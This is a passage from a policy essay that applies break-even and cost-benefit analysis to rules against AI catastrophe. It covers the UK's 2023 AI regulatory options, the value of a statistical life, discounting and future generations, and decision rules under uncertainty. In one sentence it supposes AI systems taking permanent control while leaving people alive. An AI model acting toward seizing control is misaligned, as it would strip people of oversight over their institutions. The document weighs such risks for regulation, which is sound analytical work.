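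LaTourrette and Willis then tried a single scenario. An average nuclear detonation in the model does $42 billion of damage, so the rule would pay for itself by preventing one every 100 years. With the model's highest loss, $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough. They think this method is better suited to rules that target a particular weapon, partly because terrorists can respond to a broad measure by changing their plans. By the same reasoning, an analyst could use one scenario for a rule that stops AI models from helping people make biological weapons, but would need an estimate of the total risk to assess a general duty on regulators. No model of the total risk from AI is as well developed as the insurers' model of terrorism.

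### What the UK options would have to achieve

The ten-year costs in the UK's 2023 AI assessment provide a worked example. Option 2 is a legal duty on existing regulators, and option 3 is a new AI regulator.

At an illustrative £2 million per statistical life, losing the whole UK population (about 67 million when DSIT published the assessment) would cost £134 trillion, not counting people not yet born. Losing a million people would cost £2 trillion.

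| Choice | Extra net cost | Cut in ten-year probability needed: extinction | Cut needed: one million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 instead of no new rules | £351.1 million | 1 in 380,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Option 3 instead of option 2 | £7,159 million | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 280 |

Option 2 costs about £5 per UK resident over ten years. At £2 million per statistical life, it breaks even if it lowers each resident's chance of dying in an extinction event by about 1 in 380,000. Moving from option 2 to option 3 costs about another £107 per resident. OMB pointed out in 2023 that the value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in a person's risk, and these changes are small even though extinction would be an enormous event.

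The table compares option 3 with option 2 because option 3 can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than option 2. Suppose option 2 would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 50,000 and option 3 would cut it by 1 in 15,000. Option 3 would then bring £8.9 billion in benefits at a cost of £7.5 billion, a net benefit of £1.4 billion, but option 2's net benefit would be £2.3 billion. The extra cut from choosing option 3 over option 2 would be about 1 in 21,000, which is less than the 1 in 19,000 in the table.

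Each figure also assumes that the rule prevents only one kind of disaster. If option 2 cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000,000 and the chance of the million-death disaster by 1 in 10,000, neither cut alone would justify the cost. Together they are worth £334 million, so option 2 would need only £17 million more from ordinary benefits, such as less discrimination, to break even.

These calculations don't discount the loss, although DSIT discounted its costs at 3.5% a year. At that rate, the loss from a disaster in the tenth year would count for about 71% of its full value, so the risk reduction needed to justify the cost could be up to 1.4 times larger. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the probability.

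### Adding a baseline

Suppose, for illustration, that without new rules each of the two disasters has a 0.1% chance of happening within ten years. To break even, option 2 would have to remove 0.26% of the extinction risk, and the step to option 3 would have to remove 5.3% of it. In the million-death case, option 2 would have to remove 18% of the risk. The step to option 3 can't break even in that case, because it would have to remove more than three times the assumed risk.

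Other baselines give very different answers:

| Ten-year baseline | Option 2, extinction | Step to option 3, extinction | Option 2, one million deaths | Step to option 3, one million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.026% | 0.53% | 1.8% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 5.3% | 18% | Impossible |
| 0.01% | 2.6% | 53% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.001% | 26% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

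OMB's 2023 guidance gives an example of such a table for a pollution rule whose monetised benefits fell $10 million a year short of its costs. The two unknowns were how many days of illness the rule would prevent and how much preventing each day was worth.

Officials can sometimes use such a table to decide on an option without settling on a probability. If one official puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 0.01%, they can both support option 2 as long as they believe it would remove at least 2.6% of the risk. An official who puts the chance below 1 in 380,000 can conclude that reducing that risk isn't enough alone to justify option 2, however well it works.

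"Impossible" means only that the expected benefit can't cover the cost. LaTourrette and Willis warn that averages can mislead when the worst outcomes are irreversible, and they accept that officials might reasonably pay more than the expected benefit to rule them out. Ministers who do this are buying a kind of insurance, and a break-even table at least shows them how much extra they are paying.

### Whether a rule would achieve the cut

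A break-even figure is the risk reduction a rule needs to justify its cost, but the rule may not achieve it. LaTourrette and Willis name three ways to estimate a rule's actual effect: evaluating it in practice, simulating it, and asking experts. Only evaluation in practice produces direct evidence, and officials can't count the AI catastrophes a rule has prevented. They can instead break the rule's effect into steps and look for evidence on each.

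For option 2, an analyst might put a 30% chance on the government's central team spotting the danger in advance, a 20% chance on regulators or Parliament then acting in time, and a 10% chance on that action stopping the developer responsible. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.6% reduction in the risk. At a baseline of 0.1%, that is more than twice the reduction needed to justify option 2's cost in the extinction case, but only about a thirtieth of the reduction needed in the million-death case. If the team's chance of spotting the danger were 10%, the reduction would be too small in both cases. A reviewer can challenge each step by asking, for example, how often similar teams have given useful warnings about other risks. Without estimates that can be checked in this way, Masur and Posner's criticism that break-even calculations are idle would be reasonable.

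The last step is the weakest for a national rule, because a developer anywhere could cause a global catastrophe. Suppose the UK could influence only 2% of the extinction risk. With a baseline of 0.1%, even a perfect UK rule would lower the risk by 1 in 50,000. To justify its cost, option 2 would have to remove about 13% of the risk the UK could influence, instead of 0.26% of the total risk. The extra reduction needed to justify moving to option 3 would be impossible to achieve.

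Supporters of national rules reply that such rules have effects beyond the country's own companies. Foreign developers may have to follow UK rules to sell in the UK, and other governments may copy a rule that works. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is a further assumption, so an analyst should state what share of the risk UK rules are assumed to reach. If they reached 20% of the risk, option 2 would have to remove only 1.3% of that share, and the step to option 3 would have to remove about 27% of it.

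### When almost any rule passes

The most serious objection to using break-even analysis for extinction is that the loss is so large that almost any rule can pass. For example, a law that required chatbots to display a warning label, at a cost of £10 million, would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 13.4 million. Nobody could distinguish an effect that small from no effect, so the law's supporters could always insist that the label does at least that much good.

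Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, make a similar complaint about counterterrorism. They estimated that US governments were spending $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 2001, and generously assumed that this had removed 45% of the risk. If a typical attack did $100 million of damage, the extra spending would break even only if 1,667 attacks a year would have succeeded without it. The break-even rate was about one a year for attacks on the scale of 11 September, which cost about $200 billion, and one every 30 years for a nuclear explosion in a crowded city, with a loss of $5 trillion.

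The same spending therefore looks absurd or sensible depending on the attack that officials have in mind. Mueller and Stewart argue that officials focus on the worst case because it can justify almost any spending, even though most of the money goes on protection against much smaller attacks. An AI rule could have the same problem. Most of option 3's compliance cost would fall on businesses that merely use AI, so a minister who defended the option by citing extinction would be using the largest danger to justify measures aimed mostly at smaller ones.

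Mueller and Stewart blame the way officials use such calculations, not the multiplication itself. If the loss is £134 trillion, a £10 million measure that lowers its probability by one in a million is worth far more than it costs. But nobody can explain how the warning label would prevent extinction. Its supporters would have to set out the steps, as in the example for option 2, and at least one of them would probably have almost no chance of happening.

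Passing the break-even test also doesn't make a rule the best use of the money. The same £10 million could pay for research into whether AI models can help design a biological weapon. Both measures have the same break-even figure, so officials should choose the one with better evidence of a larger effect.

Analysts can also show the result with and without extinction. If option 2 passes only when extinction is included, ministers should know that their decision depends on the largest and least certain loss. In some cases officials should reject a rule. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2010 risk dictionary, as reproduced by the IADC Lexicon, illustrates break-even analysis with a security policy that would be worth its cost only if it made an attack about a hundred times less likely. Officials in the example think the policy is unlikely to achieve this and reject it.

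Insurance premiums can provide a rough check on such judgements for terrorism, but not for human extinction. In 2009 the median yearly premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541. Mueller and Stewart infer from this that insurers put the chance of an attack on such a property below 1 in 30,000 a year.

### Benefits lost and risks added

A rule can do harm that its assessment leaves out. Harper and colleagues cite research suggesting that airport security has led some people to drive instead of fly, causing about 500 extra road deaths a year. That estimate covers all airport security, not just scanners. But if the scanners caused even about 22 road deaths a year, at $9.1 million per statistical life, their total cost would double, and so would the number of attacks they must prevent to justify it. TSA replied that it had no evidence of more than a negligible effect on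 driving.

Rules on AI could similarly delay useful products. Suppose option 2 held back medical software that would have saved 50 lives a year for ten years. Those 500 lives are worth £1 billion, so the net cost would rise from £351 million to £1,351 million. To break even, option 2 would then have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 99,000, nearly four times the original target.

If a rule might also make a catastrophe more likely, analysts should subtract that increase from the rule's risk reduction before comparing it with the break-even figure. If option 2 lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 in one way and raised it by 1 in 120,000 in another, the net reduction would be only 1 in 600,000, and option 2 would fall short of the break-even figure.

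Opponents of a rule need evidence for these effects, just as supporters need evidence for the benefits. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier as saying that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. In his example, a nuclear power plant could melt down, but a country that doesn't build one could run short of power and collapse. An opponent who claims that an AI rule would drive developers abroad should therefore estimate how many would leave, how much weaker the safeguards would be there, and how much more likely a catastrophe would become.

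## Valuing the loss and counting future generations

The break-even figures for the UK's options are based on a loss of £134 trillion if everyone in the country died, or 67 million people at an illustrative £2 million each. That total depends on how officials value a small risk of death, whether they treat a disaster as worse than the sum of its deaths, how much they discount later losses, and whether they count people who would never be born.

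### Where the value of a statistical life comes from

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose a safety measure lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people, and so prevents one expected death. If they would pay $1,180 each, they would pay $11.8 million together, and that sum is the value of one statistical life. The US Transportation Department's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, as Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

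Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or they can look at what people do, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets or how much extra pay they want for servicing a nuclear reactor. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies mainly on surveys. Wage studies measure how workers feel about a familiar danger to themselves, so they provide little evidence about a disaster that would also kill the workers' families and neighbours.

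US agencies use the same dollar value for preventing a death whether the person is rich or poor. OMB endorsed this practice in 2023, although richer people will generally pay more to avoid the same risk. If agencies used a higher value for the rich, an attack on a wealthy city would count as a greater loss than an equally deadly attack on a poor one.

### Multiplying by a whole population

The argument for multiplying the value of a statistical life by a whole population is that each person's risk changes only slightly. A rule that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million lowers each UK resident's risk of death by one in a million. At £2 million per statistical life, that is worth £2 to each resident and £134 million to all of them. Multiplying £2 million by the whole population gives £134 trillion, roughly 50 times the UK's yearly output. That figure is a step in the calculation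 and is not meant as an amount the country could pay to escape certain extinction.

The method doesn't work for large changes in risk. If a rule lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, the same multiplication would value it at £200,000 per resident, children included. Most people don't have £200,000 to spend, so their wealth limits what they would pay, and that amount can't keep rising in proportion to the risk. If officials instead asked how much money people would accept in return for a large risk of death, many would refuse any sum, so the resulting value may have no upper limit.

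A second dispute is about whether deaths count for more when people die together. If each UK resident faces a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 67 will die. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies at once, the expected number of deaths is also about 67, so the monetary value is the same. Many people would still think the second risk worse, because extinction would also end every family and institution. The usual reply is that each death matters equally, and that a government which pays extra to prevent deaths in large groups will save fewer people overall. Assessors who multiply by the population are assuming this reply is right.

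Officials sometimes adjust the value they place on preventing a death according to how people die. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher value for cancer risks than for accidents, because death from cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest doing the same for engineered pandemics and for nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war. Even doubling the value would change the result far less than the disagreement about probability does.

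### Paying extra to avoid a disaster

People are risk-averse when they prefer a certain outcome to an uncertain one with the same expected value. For example, a factory owner may be willing to pay up to £1,200 a year for fire insurance although expected claims are £1,000. The £1,200 is the certainty equivalent of the fire risk, meaning the certain loss that the owner considers just as bad. The expected loss is £200 lower, so it understates how bad the owner considers the risk.

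In 2023 OMB told agencies to account for risk aversion where practicable. They could ignore it if a rule had only modest effects on each person or if people could fully insure themselves, but neither condition holds for an AI catastrophe. OMB also noted that a rule is worth more if it helps most when people are otherwise badly off, because an extra dollar matters more to people who have lost a lot.

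For losses of income, OMB offered a formula that can be written as

certain loss = 1 − [p × a^(1−e) + (1 − p)]^(1 ÷ (1−e))

where p is the probability of the disaster, a is the share of income left after it, and e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At OMB's value of 1.4, a 1% chance of losing half one's income is as bad as a certain loss of 0.79%, compared with an expected loss of 0.5%. A 1% chance of losing 90% is as bad as a certain loss of 3.7%, about four times the expected loss. For a 99% loss of income, it is about twelve times.

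This formula is better suited to valuing survivors' poverty than to valuing deaths. The value of a statistical life already reflects people's aversion to risking their own lives, so multiplying it by four or twelve could count that aversion twice.

An obvious objection is that agencies had no reliable way to apply the guidance to catastrophes. OMB conceded that people judge small chances of huge losses badly, both in surveys and in markets, and that it is hard to find out what they would pay to avoid unprecedented risks or risks to future generations. Agencies could choose among several models of people's preferences, and the choice greatly affects how large a loss they count. Under the lowest estimate of e (the elasticity of marginal utility) behind OMB's average, 0.5, a 1% chance of losing 90% of income is as bad as losing 1.4% for sure. Under the highest estimate, 4, it is as bad as losing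 55% for sure.

An agency that left risk aversion out of its monetary estimates was supposed to list it as a non-monetized effect. Many agencies would probably have done that for a catastrophe.

### When the expected loss has no limit

In OMB's formula, the extra amount people would pay keeps growing as the disaster takes more of their income. In 2009, in work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this can make the expected loss infinite under certain assumptions, a result known as the dismal theorem.

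Weitzman argued from a lack of data that extreme losses become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody can tell its exact width from a short record. The curve might be much wider than it looks, so extreme outcomes deserve more probability than any single bell curve would give them.

The other assumption is strong risk aversion, under which the harm from losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. In this simplified example, e is 2 and the harm equals 1/s − 1, where s is the share of income left.

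| Share of income left | Harm | Probability | Harm × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 |

Each row is ten times less likely than the one above it but about ten times as harmful, so it adds nearly 0.1 to the expected loss. If the rows continue forever, the total has no limit. Weitzman's own proof is about the amount people would give up today to be slightly better off in the future, and that amount grows without limit for the same reason.

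Changing either assumption makes the total finite. If each row were a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would be about 0.1. It would be about 0.06 with the original probabilities and OMB's value of 1.4 instead of 2.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One of his main objections was to the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as income approaches zero. On that assumption, a society would give up almost everything to remove even a minute chance of losing all its income. Real societies don't behave like this, and they spend only modest sums on tracking asteroids, for example, although a large one could end civilisation.

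A cap on the loss also makes the total finite, but the result may depend on the cap. The expected loss is 0.29 if the table stops at its third row and 0.59 if it continues until people have a millionth of their income left. With stronger risk aversion (an e of 3), the same change in the cap raises the expected loss from about 55 to about 55,600. Weitzman's model has such a cap, based on the value people place on the survival of civilisation, and the expected loss grows without limit as that value rises.

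An impact assessment that values deaths in the usual way already caps the loss, because a country can't lose more people than it has. With a maximum loss of £134 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of at most £134 million. Officials can therefore calculate an expected loss from AI despite the dismal theorem. But the theorem is a reason to check how much the result depends on the cap, and it implies that most of the expected loss may lie in the outcomes they were tempted to leave out.

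### Losses in 50 and 150 years

The choice of discount rate matters much less than the choice of probability for a disaster in the next decade, but it can determine the result for one in the next century. The table shows the share of a loss that remains after discounting. The UK figures for 150 years assume that the last published rate continues after year 125, where the Treasury's main schedule ends.

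| Guidance | Yearly rate | Loss in 50 years | Loss in 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 (higher rate) | 7% | 3.4% | 0.004% |
| US, 2003 (lower rate) | 3% | 22.8% | 1.2% |
| US, 2023 | 2%, falling to 1.1% | 37.2% | 7.9% |
| UK standard rate, February 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 19.7% | 1.5% |
| UK rate for health and life, February 2026 | 1.5%, falling to 1.07% | 49.6% | 16.2% |

A million deaths 150 years from now count the same as 39 deaths today at a 7% discount rate, and the same as 79,000 under the 2023 schedule. The 2003 text, though, lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on future generations.

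According to the American Economic Association, people generally justified the 7% rate as accounting for either effects on investment or economy-wide risk. The 2023 revision dealt with both separately. In its appendix on discount rates, OMB (2023) started from the average after-inflation yield on US government debt over 30 years, 1.7%, and added 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation.

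OMB's discount rate falls over time because nobody knows what future interest rates will be. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, a dollar of loss 150 years from now counts for 22 cents today at 1% and about 1 cent at 3%. The average is about 12 cents, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.4%, lower than the 2% average of the two rates. Over 50 years, the corresponding rate is about 1.8%. It falls as the period gets longer because the lower rate accounts for more of the average value. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates to calculate its schedule, which reaches 1.1% in 2164.

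HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a lower discount rate for effects on health and life than the 3.5% that DSIT used in its AI assessment. Part of the standard rate reflects the expectation that people will be richer and so value an extra pound less. The Treasury leaves this part out for health because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise. At the health rate, deaths in the tenth year count for 86% of their full value, so discounting increases the risk reduction that a UK rule needs by a factor of at most 1.16, instead of 1.4.

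### The Green Book's allowance for catastrophe

The UK's standard rate includes an allowance for catastrophe. The Treasury adds up three parts:

3.5% = 0.5% for impatience + 1.0% for catastrophic risk + 2.0% for rising incomes

It describes the catastrophic part, L, as an allowance for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes.

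The allowance makes sense for a bridge. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year of destroying the bridge or the town it serves, the chance that anyone will still be using the bridge in 50 years is about 61%. Officials should therefore give less weight to its benefits in that year.

The allowance has the wrong effect for a rule that prevents such disasters. Officials use the same 1% whether or not the government adopts the rule, so the rule gets no credit for making the future more secure. They also discount its later benefits as they would any other rule's. If the Treasury became more worried about AI and raised L to 2%, a benefit in 50 years would count for about 12% of its full value instead of 20%. In a policy paper on the discount rate, HM Treasury notes that a high L implies that society should consume relatively more in the near term. To value prevention, officials have to estimate,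 separately from the discount rate, how much a rule lowers the probability of catastrophe and multiply that by the loss.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, describes L as a mixture of existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. L is not an official estimate of the chance of extinction. Taken literally, 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century.

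Freeman and Groom recommended a standard rate of 3%. They would keep L at 1% but justify it differently, as an addition to the rate for projects that bring smaller benefits when the economy does badly. For what they call social insurance, such as pandemic preparedness, they would set L at −0.5%, because these projects help most when society is in serious trouble. This would lower the rate to 1.5%, so a benefit in 50 years would count for 52% of its full value instead of 25%. They also think the possibility of rare economic disasters should lower the rate by half a percentage point, because it gives people a reason to save more.

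A department could argue that a rule to prevent AI disasters is a kind of social insurance, though under the proposal the department would need the Treasury's agreement. The argument works best for a disaster that leaves many poor survivors, for whom each pound matters more, and less well for extinction, which leaves no survivors. The UK government has since lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

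### People who would never be born

Future people can enter the calculation in two ways. If an AI disaster kills a million people 40 years from now, some of the victims will be people not yet born. Governments already count such deaths when they assess nuclear waste or climate change, and the only dispute is about how much to discount them. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and people disagree about whether that is a loss at all.

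On discounting, OMB wrote in 2023 that future citizens can't take part in today's decisions, so today's society must give their interests some consideration. It noted the view that governments should treat all generations equally, but added that governments holding this view may still discount money if later generations will be richer. When an assessment covers more than 50 years, the UK Treasury asks for a second calculation without the 0.5% that the discount rate includes for impatience. CETEx, a research centre, urged the Treasury to set that figure to zero. Freeman and Groom would keep the 0.5% and drop the second calculation, but they want officials to publish the undiscounted effects on each generation so that readers can discuss fairness separately.

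None of these positions settles whether it is bad if someone never exists. On one view it isn't, because there is nobody for whom it is bad. On the opposite view, a world with more good lives is better, so the loss from extinction would go far beyond the deaths it caused.

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by today's population implicitly gives no weight to people not yet born. To see how much this matters, suppose that without a catastrophe about 130 million people would be born worldwide each year for the next thousand years, and that an analyst counts each as equal to one person alive today.

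| Who counts | Loss from extinction, in lives |
|---|---|
| Only the 8.2 billion people alive now | 8.2 billion |
| Future people too, discounted at 7% | 10.1 billion |
| Future people too, discounted at 3% | 12.5 billion |
| Future people too, discounted at 1% | 21.2 billion |
| Future people too, not discounted | 138 billion |

At the discount rates US agencies use now, counting people who would never be born raises the loss by about a quarter to a half. Without discounting, the loss is 17 times larger, and it would be thousands of times larger if humanity lasted a million years. Discounting future people at 7% is therefore close to leaving them out of the assessment.

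Analysts can avoid deciding whether to count future generations by showing the result with and without them. If a rule passes when only living people are counted, ministers don't have to settle the question.

Assessments could also count what living people would pay for the sake of future generations. Shulman and Thornley draw on Posner and Sunstein, who argue that cost-benefit analysis should include people's willingness to pay for their moral commitments. The US Justice Department reasoned similarly when it assessed a rule on access for disabled people, noting that the benefits would exceed the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay just pennies on average to make buildings accessible. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's distant future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, perhaps on refuges where survivors could begin to rebuild civilisation.

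Such payments can change as people think about the question. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. That share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences. Officials would have to choose between the prompted and unprompted answers.

### The case from people alive today

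Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think the argument from future generations is too demanding. If a government counted the 138 billion lives in the table at $7 million per statistical life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth almost $1 trillion. A government that followed this reasoning consistently would impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept it.

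Their own calculation concerns a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. It includes vaccine research, a network that monitors wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit as follows:

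1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. For 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives saved.
3. At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

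About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley used deliberately cautious inputs. With less cautious ones (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

The estimated 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is the weakest number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a large set of worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. They consider this a modest claim but don't derive the figure from evidence on each measure. On their cautious inputs, the programme needs a cut of about 0.062 percentage points to break even, so it would fail if their estimate were halved.

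Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the total risk also has weaknesses. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next century, 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, into a 17% chance of global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. But Ord's figure for AI is the chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without 5 billion deaths, for example if AI systems took control permanently and left people alive. A nuclear war might also kill fewer than 5 billion, and Shulman expects less severe famine than the estimate they cite. These doubts matter less because the calculation depends on how much the programme lowers the risk, and the total only limits how large that reduction can be.

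The result also depends on how Shulman and Thornley value deaths. Health economists often value years of healthy life instead. At $100,000 per year, the benefit is about $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. They think many of the individual measures would still pass.

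Some measures can be justified without estimates for an unprecedented event. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the US about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another like it by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley conclude that this alone justifies the pandemic measures, which make up most of the programme's cost. There has been no comparable AI disaster, so the case for the AI measures depends more on forecasts.

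Those measures are cheap, however. Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. On their cautious inputs, this spending would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. An agency could use their method to assess a rule on AI developers, but it couldn't adopt their conclusion, because their programme is mostly public spending. The agency would have to estimate the costs of its own rule, including delays to useful products, and how much the rule lowers the risk.

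## Choosing an option and reporting a tail that has no number

Officials can value the loss and calculate a break-even probability, but experts' estimates may fall on both sides of it. Ministers then have to choose an option without an agreed probability. One shortcut is to treat every outcome as equally likely, which Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls essentially arbitrary. With two outcomes, extinction and no extinction, each gets 50%. If an official splits "no extinction" into great prosperity, modest gains and no change, the probability assigned to extinction falls to 25%, even though the evidence is the same. Other decision rules don't use probabilities.

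### The least bad worst case

Under the maximin rule, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, maximin leads to B, and most people would probably agree with that choice.

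The example is persuasive partly because choosing B means giving up so little. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when three conditions hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the worst case must be realistic. The first and third conditions plausibly hold for AI, but the second is doubtful. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

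In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous. But in *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. The 2024 paper gives an example in which allowing a new technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin would ban the technology to avoid the $10 million loss. The rule also fails when a country faces many possible catastrophes, because paying to eliminate one could leave nothing for the others, or for ordinary hazards with a 90% chance of happening.

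Sunstein therefore recommends that officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

Maximin gives an odd answer when no option rules the catastrophe out. Neither option 2 (a legal duty on existing regulators) nor option 3 (a new AI regulator) in the UK's 2023 AI assessment could guarantee survival, so extinction is the worst case under both. Option 3 would also have cost the country more money beforehand. Strictly applied, maximin therefore ranks doing nothing first, option 2 second and option 3 last.

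### The smallest possible regret

Regret is the gap between the result of the chosen option and the best result that any option would have achieved. Under minimax regret, officials work out the largest regret each option could cause and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies this rule to the UK options, using option 3's extra net cost of about £7.2 billion and a loss of £134 trillion if everyone in the country died.

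| What happens | Regret of choosing option 2 | Regret of choosing option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 3 would make no difference | £0 | £7.2 billion |
| Option 3 would avert extinction | About £134 trillion | £0 |
| Largest regret | About £134 trillion | £7.2 billion |

Minimax regret favours option 3 at any probability of the second row above zero. Officials whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand can therefore agree on the choice without agreeing on the probability. But ignoring how small the probability is is also the rule's main defect. It would favour option 3 even if the chance that the option would avert extinction were one in a billion, when the expected benefit would be £134,000 and the cost £7.2 billion. The £10 million warning label for chatbots would also pass unless someone could prove it useless.

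The result also depends on which rows officials include. A strict rule could hold back useful AI, so the table should include the benefits lost. A loss as small as the £3 billion in AI revenue that Frontier Economics estimated doesn't change the result here, because adding it brings option 3's regret to only £10.2 billion.

Larger losses can reverse the choice. Suppose opponents of option 3 add a row in which it delays an AI system that would have stopped a pandemic from killing everyone in the UK. The regret of choosing option 3 is then £134 trillion plus its £7.2 billion cost. The largest regret of choosing option 2 is slightly smaller, at £134 trillion minus the £7.2 billion saved, so minimax regret now favours option 2, and the opponents did not have to show that their row was likely. If the disaster that option 3 might avert would kill a million people, a loss of £2 trillion, option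 3 loses to a row in which it could cost the country only about 7% of its output over ten years.

Officials could restrict the table to realistic outcomes, as Gardiner suggests. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has made at least a rough judgement of its probability.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, favours a compromise called α-maxmin, in which officials take a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases. They must decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. Farber likes the method because it puts these value judgements in front of elected or appointed officials instead of hiding them in technical analysis.

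The weight on the worst case plays much the same role as the missing probability. If option 3 ruled out extinction without losing any benefits, it would win whenever that weight exceeded about 1 in 19,000, which is also its break-even figure. People asked how pessimistic they are will usually give a much larger weight. At a weight of 10%, option 2 would win only if its best case brought more than about £15 trillion in benefits that option 3 would prevent.

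Farber also discusses Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND. Analysts run a model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for policies that perform well in most of them, find what makes those policies fail, and redesign them. For AI, the assumptions might include when dangerous systems arrive and how many developers work abroad. The method can lead officials to a better option than any on their original list, but only if they have a good enough model.

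### The precautionary principle

EU officials can also appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), it applies when officials have identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. In that case, the lack of a probability does not justify inaction. Officials should also take account of a minority view held by credible scientists, which matters for AI because experts disagree so much.

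The EU treaty prescribes the precautionary principle only for the environment, but the Commission also applies it to human, animal and plant health. A rule to prevent AI-assisted pandemics would fit easily within that scope, but a rule to prevent a gradual loss of human control over institutions would fit less well unless someone showed how that loss threatened health.

Critics sometimes treat the principle as a demand for zero risk, an aim the Commission explicitly rejects. It wants precautionary measures to

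- be proportionate to the level of protection that society has chosen;
- treat similar cases alike, and resemble measures in comparable fields;
- follow a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including an economic analysis where feasible;
- change as scientific knowledge improves.

Officials therefore can't use the principle to avoid an impact assessment. The principle also doesn't necessarily lead to a law, since the Commission counts a research programme, a public warning and even a decision to do nothing as possible responses.

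The principle helps officials decide whether they may act, but it helps much less in choosing between two ways of acting. The Commission treats the acceptable level of risk as a political decision, so one minister could apply the principle and choose option 2 while another chose option 3.

The precautionary principle may be more useful for deciding who has to produce the evidence. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. The principle also lets officials require other producers, case by case, to show that a product is safe. Such a rule for AI might require a developer to show before release that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's tests would also give analysts some of the data they lack.

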